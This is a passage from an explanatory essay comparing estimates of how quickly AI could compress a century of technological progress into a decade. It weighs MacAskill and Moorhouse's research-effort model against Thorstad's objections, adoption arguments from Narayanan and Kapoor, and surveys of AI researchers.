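Other estimates start from the amount of research effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the supply of skilled researchers has set the pace of technological progress, and that human research effort grows by only about 4% a year. At that rate, the 600-fold increase their model requires would take more than 160 years instead of ten.

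AI research effort grows much faster. They estimate that the computing power for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold each year, while the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold. Together, these changes let companies run 25 times as many equally capable AI workers each year. The estimate excludes improvements in each worker's intelligence.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade when AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, which they think is fairly likely within twenty years and possible well within ten. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, there would be little warning. It would rise from less than 0.2% of human research effort two years before that point to over 600 times human effort two years after it.

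The 600-fold requirement already allows for two kinds of diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The table shows how long AI research effort would take, after matching human effort, to meet that requirement and the stricter 10,000-fold one, which also allows for slow experiments.

| Yearly growth in AI research effort | Time to grow 600-fold | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
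|---|---|---|
| 25-fold (the present trend) | 2 years | 3 years |
| 5-fold (their conservative scenario) | 4 years | 6 years |
| 2-fold | 9 years | 13 years |

In the conservative scenario, the model without the extra allowance gives more than three hundred years of progress in the decade. The conclusion would therefore hold even if the trend slowed a great deal.

The trends themselves are uncertain. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing used to train leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, with a 90% range for recent years of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. The larger doubt is whether a millionfold increase in AI workers would be as useful as a millionfold increase in human researchers. Copies of one model have the same training and may well make the same guesses, so they could duplicate each other's work far more than human researchers do.

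### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) criticises the stronger claim that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. To show how much growth this requires, he points out that machine intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by Bostrom, it does so in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

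Thorstad first objects that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argues that a small gain in intelligence leads to at least as large a gain in the ability to design machines. He cites Alan Turing, who was only somewhat cleverer than the average person but helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that a single case from the easy early days of computing doesn't show that the gains would continue. Bostrom's argument has a similar gap. Researchers who had just copied a human brain in software might quickly find many improvements, but rapid early progress is normal for a new technology and often stops.

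His second objection is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep improving computer chips at the same pace rose 18-fold. That is only about 7% a year, but progress ten times faster would use up the easy ideas ten times faster. Research effort would then have to nearly double every year to maintain the pace. This is close to what MacAskill and Moorhouse's model requires, so the two sides largely agree about diminishing returns but disagree about whether AI can supply the effort.

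Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for a fast transition. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a program's steps become instant and the rest don't change, the program runs only ten times faster. If research works in the same way, a century of progress can happen in a decade only if at most a tenth of current research time goes to work that can't be sped up. If the share is 30%, a century of progress takes at least 30 years, however many AI researchers there are. Better chips also need mines, factories and power stations, which add to the delay.

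Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only steady gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting. Whether a gain looks steady or exponential depends on the scale, however. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio.

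Thorstad invites his opponents to find a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. The length of the tasks that AI can complete is now a candidate. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a doubling time of about seven months, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that it has been 89 days since 2024. But a system that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent, so this trend doesn't establish Bostrom's model either.

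Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt growth that accelerates without limit. But a short transition doesn't require limitless acceleration, and he leaves aside weaker economic claims, which he says deserve serious consideration.

The same is true of an objection in an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation about models where machines produce more machines. Output in these models is proportional to the number of machines raised to a power α. If α is 1, output grows at a constant rate. If α is even slightly lower, the growth rate falls over time, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in a finite time. The essay calls explosive growth a trivial result of this "knife edge". Over a limited period, though, a small departure from 1 makes little difference. If α were 0.95, the growth rate would fall by only about 29% while the number of machines grew a thousandfold. At 0.8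 it would fall by three-quarters, which would lengthen the transition considerably.

### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. They argue that the last stage can go only as fast as people, firms and institutions can change. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and production around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They therefore expect AI's economic effects to spread over decades.

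The comparison with electricity fits the AI that firms now buy, and the software companies described earlier have had some of the same trouble. It fits a superintelligent system less well, because such a system could redesign a factory and train its workers, which electric motors couldn't do. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start and replace older competitors that are slow to change.

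In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 90% of office jobs and similar work to actually doing half of them. He guesses that there is a 25% chance this takes less than three years and a 50% chance it takes less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after they had become valuable in them, and he thinks AI has so far spread faster.

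Jones and Tonetti's simulations, in which machines take over one task after another, suggest a slower transition, with growth no higher than about 10% a year by 2040.

### What AI researchers expect

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one of the first surveys on the question. Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached human level.

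A larger series of surveys, running since 2016, asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In one question, respondents assume that such machines exist and estimate how likely it is that global technological progress will then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. In the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, the median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

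Most of these researchers therefore expected a great acceleration eventually, but not immediately. Their estimates also start when machines can do every task, including fixing pipes and caring for patients, which is later than MacAskill and Moorhouse's starting point. A decade with a century's worth of progress could be over before machines can do all of that.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 1,580 respondents to the latest survey. The organisers collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only 10% of invited researchers replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

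When the researchers estimated instead when machines could do every occupation, the median date was 2098. The 56-year gap isn't a forecast of slow adoption, because this question too is about when full automation becomes possible, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains of the previous survey. The same researchers gave very different dates for two similar events, so their answers about the speed of change may also depend heavily on the wording. The dates assume no "major negative disruption" to science, as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* puts it, so they probably don't allow for a long deliberate pause.

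### What each estimate measures

| Source | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's model, as Thorstad describes it | Machines begin to improve themselves rapidly | Intelligence has grown a thousandfold | 18 months |
| IEEE Spectrum | World growth clearly leaves its normal range | Output has grown about a millionfold | 5 years |
| Roodman's curve for Open Philanthropy | Output grows by 30% a year | The curve reaches infinity | 7 years |
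| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | AI matches human research effort | A century's worth of new technology exists | Under 10 years |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge jobs | AI does half of them | Even chance of under 10 years |
| Müller and Bostrom | Machines reach human level | Superintelligence exists | Under 30 years |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | Machines can do every task | Technological progress is ten times faster | 20% chance within 2 years, 80% within 30 |
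| Narayanan and Kapoor | A method is invented | People and firms use it widely | Decades |

Several of these could be true at once. AI might match human researchers in 2035 and produce a century's worth of new technology by 2045, while hospitals and schools were still adopting it in 2070. That would fit both MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that invention will be fast and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption will be slow.

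Other differences are about facts. If a third of research time can't be sped up, Thorstad's bottlenecks are incompatible with a century of progress in a decade. Alexander's estimate of an even chance of under ten years conflicts with the estimate of several decades, since both concern use. The disagreement is over whether AI can speed up its own adoption. Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks conflicts with Binder's of about a year, which seems much better supported because it comes from data on real factories.

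### Why daily life would take longer to settle

Many delays in adopting a technology have nothing to do with the speed of invention. In 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this may have been because the regulators have to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

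Delays like this also add up. Suppose an ordinary century brings 100 major inventions, one a year, and each takes 20 years to become part of normal life. People are then adjusting to about 20 inventions at any time. Now suppose all 100 arrive within ten years. If people can adjust to all of them at once, the last becomes normal in year 30, but for a decade they face five times as many changes at once as before. If they can still adjust to only 20 at a time, they need about a century.

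People could shorten the transition by skipping some inventions, as many countries adopted mobile phones without first building landlines to every home. AI could also handle much of the paperwork and teach people new skills. But people would still need time to decide what to allow, and rushing those decisions can be dangerous. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban Missile Crisis, believed that if the US had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

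Some habits change only when a new generation grows up with different ones, which currently takes several decades. Longer lives would slow this down, because people with the old habits would still be alive. An early medical breakthrough could therefore prolong the social part of the transition.
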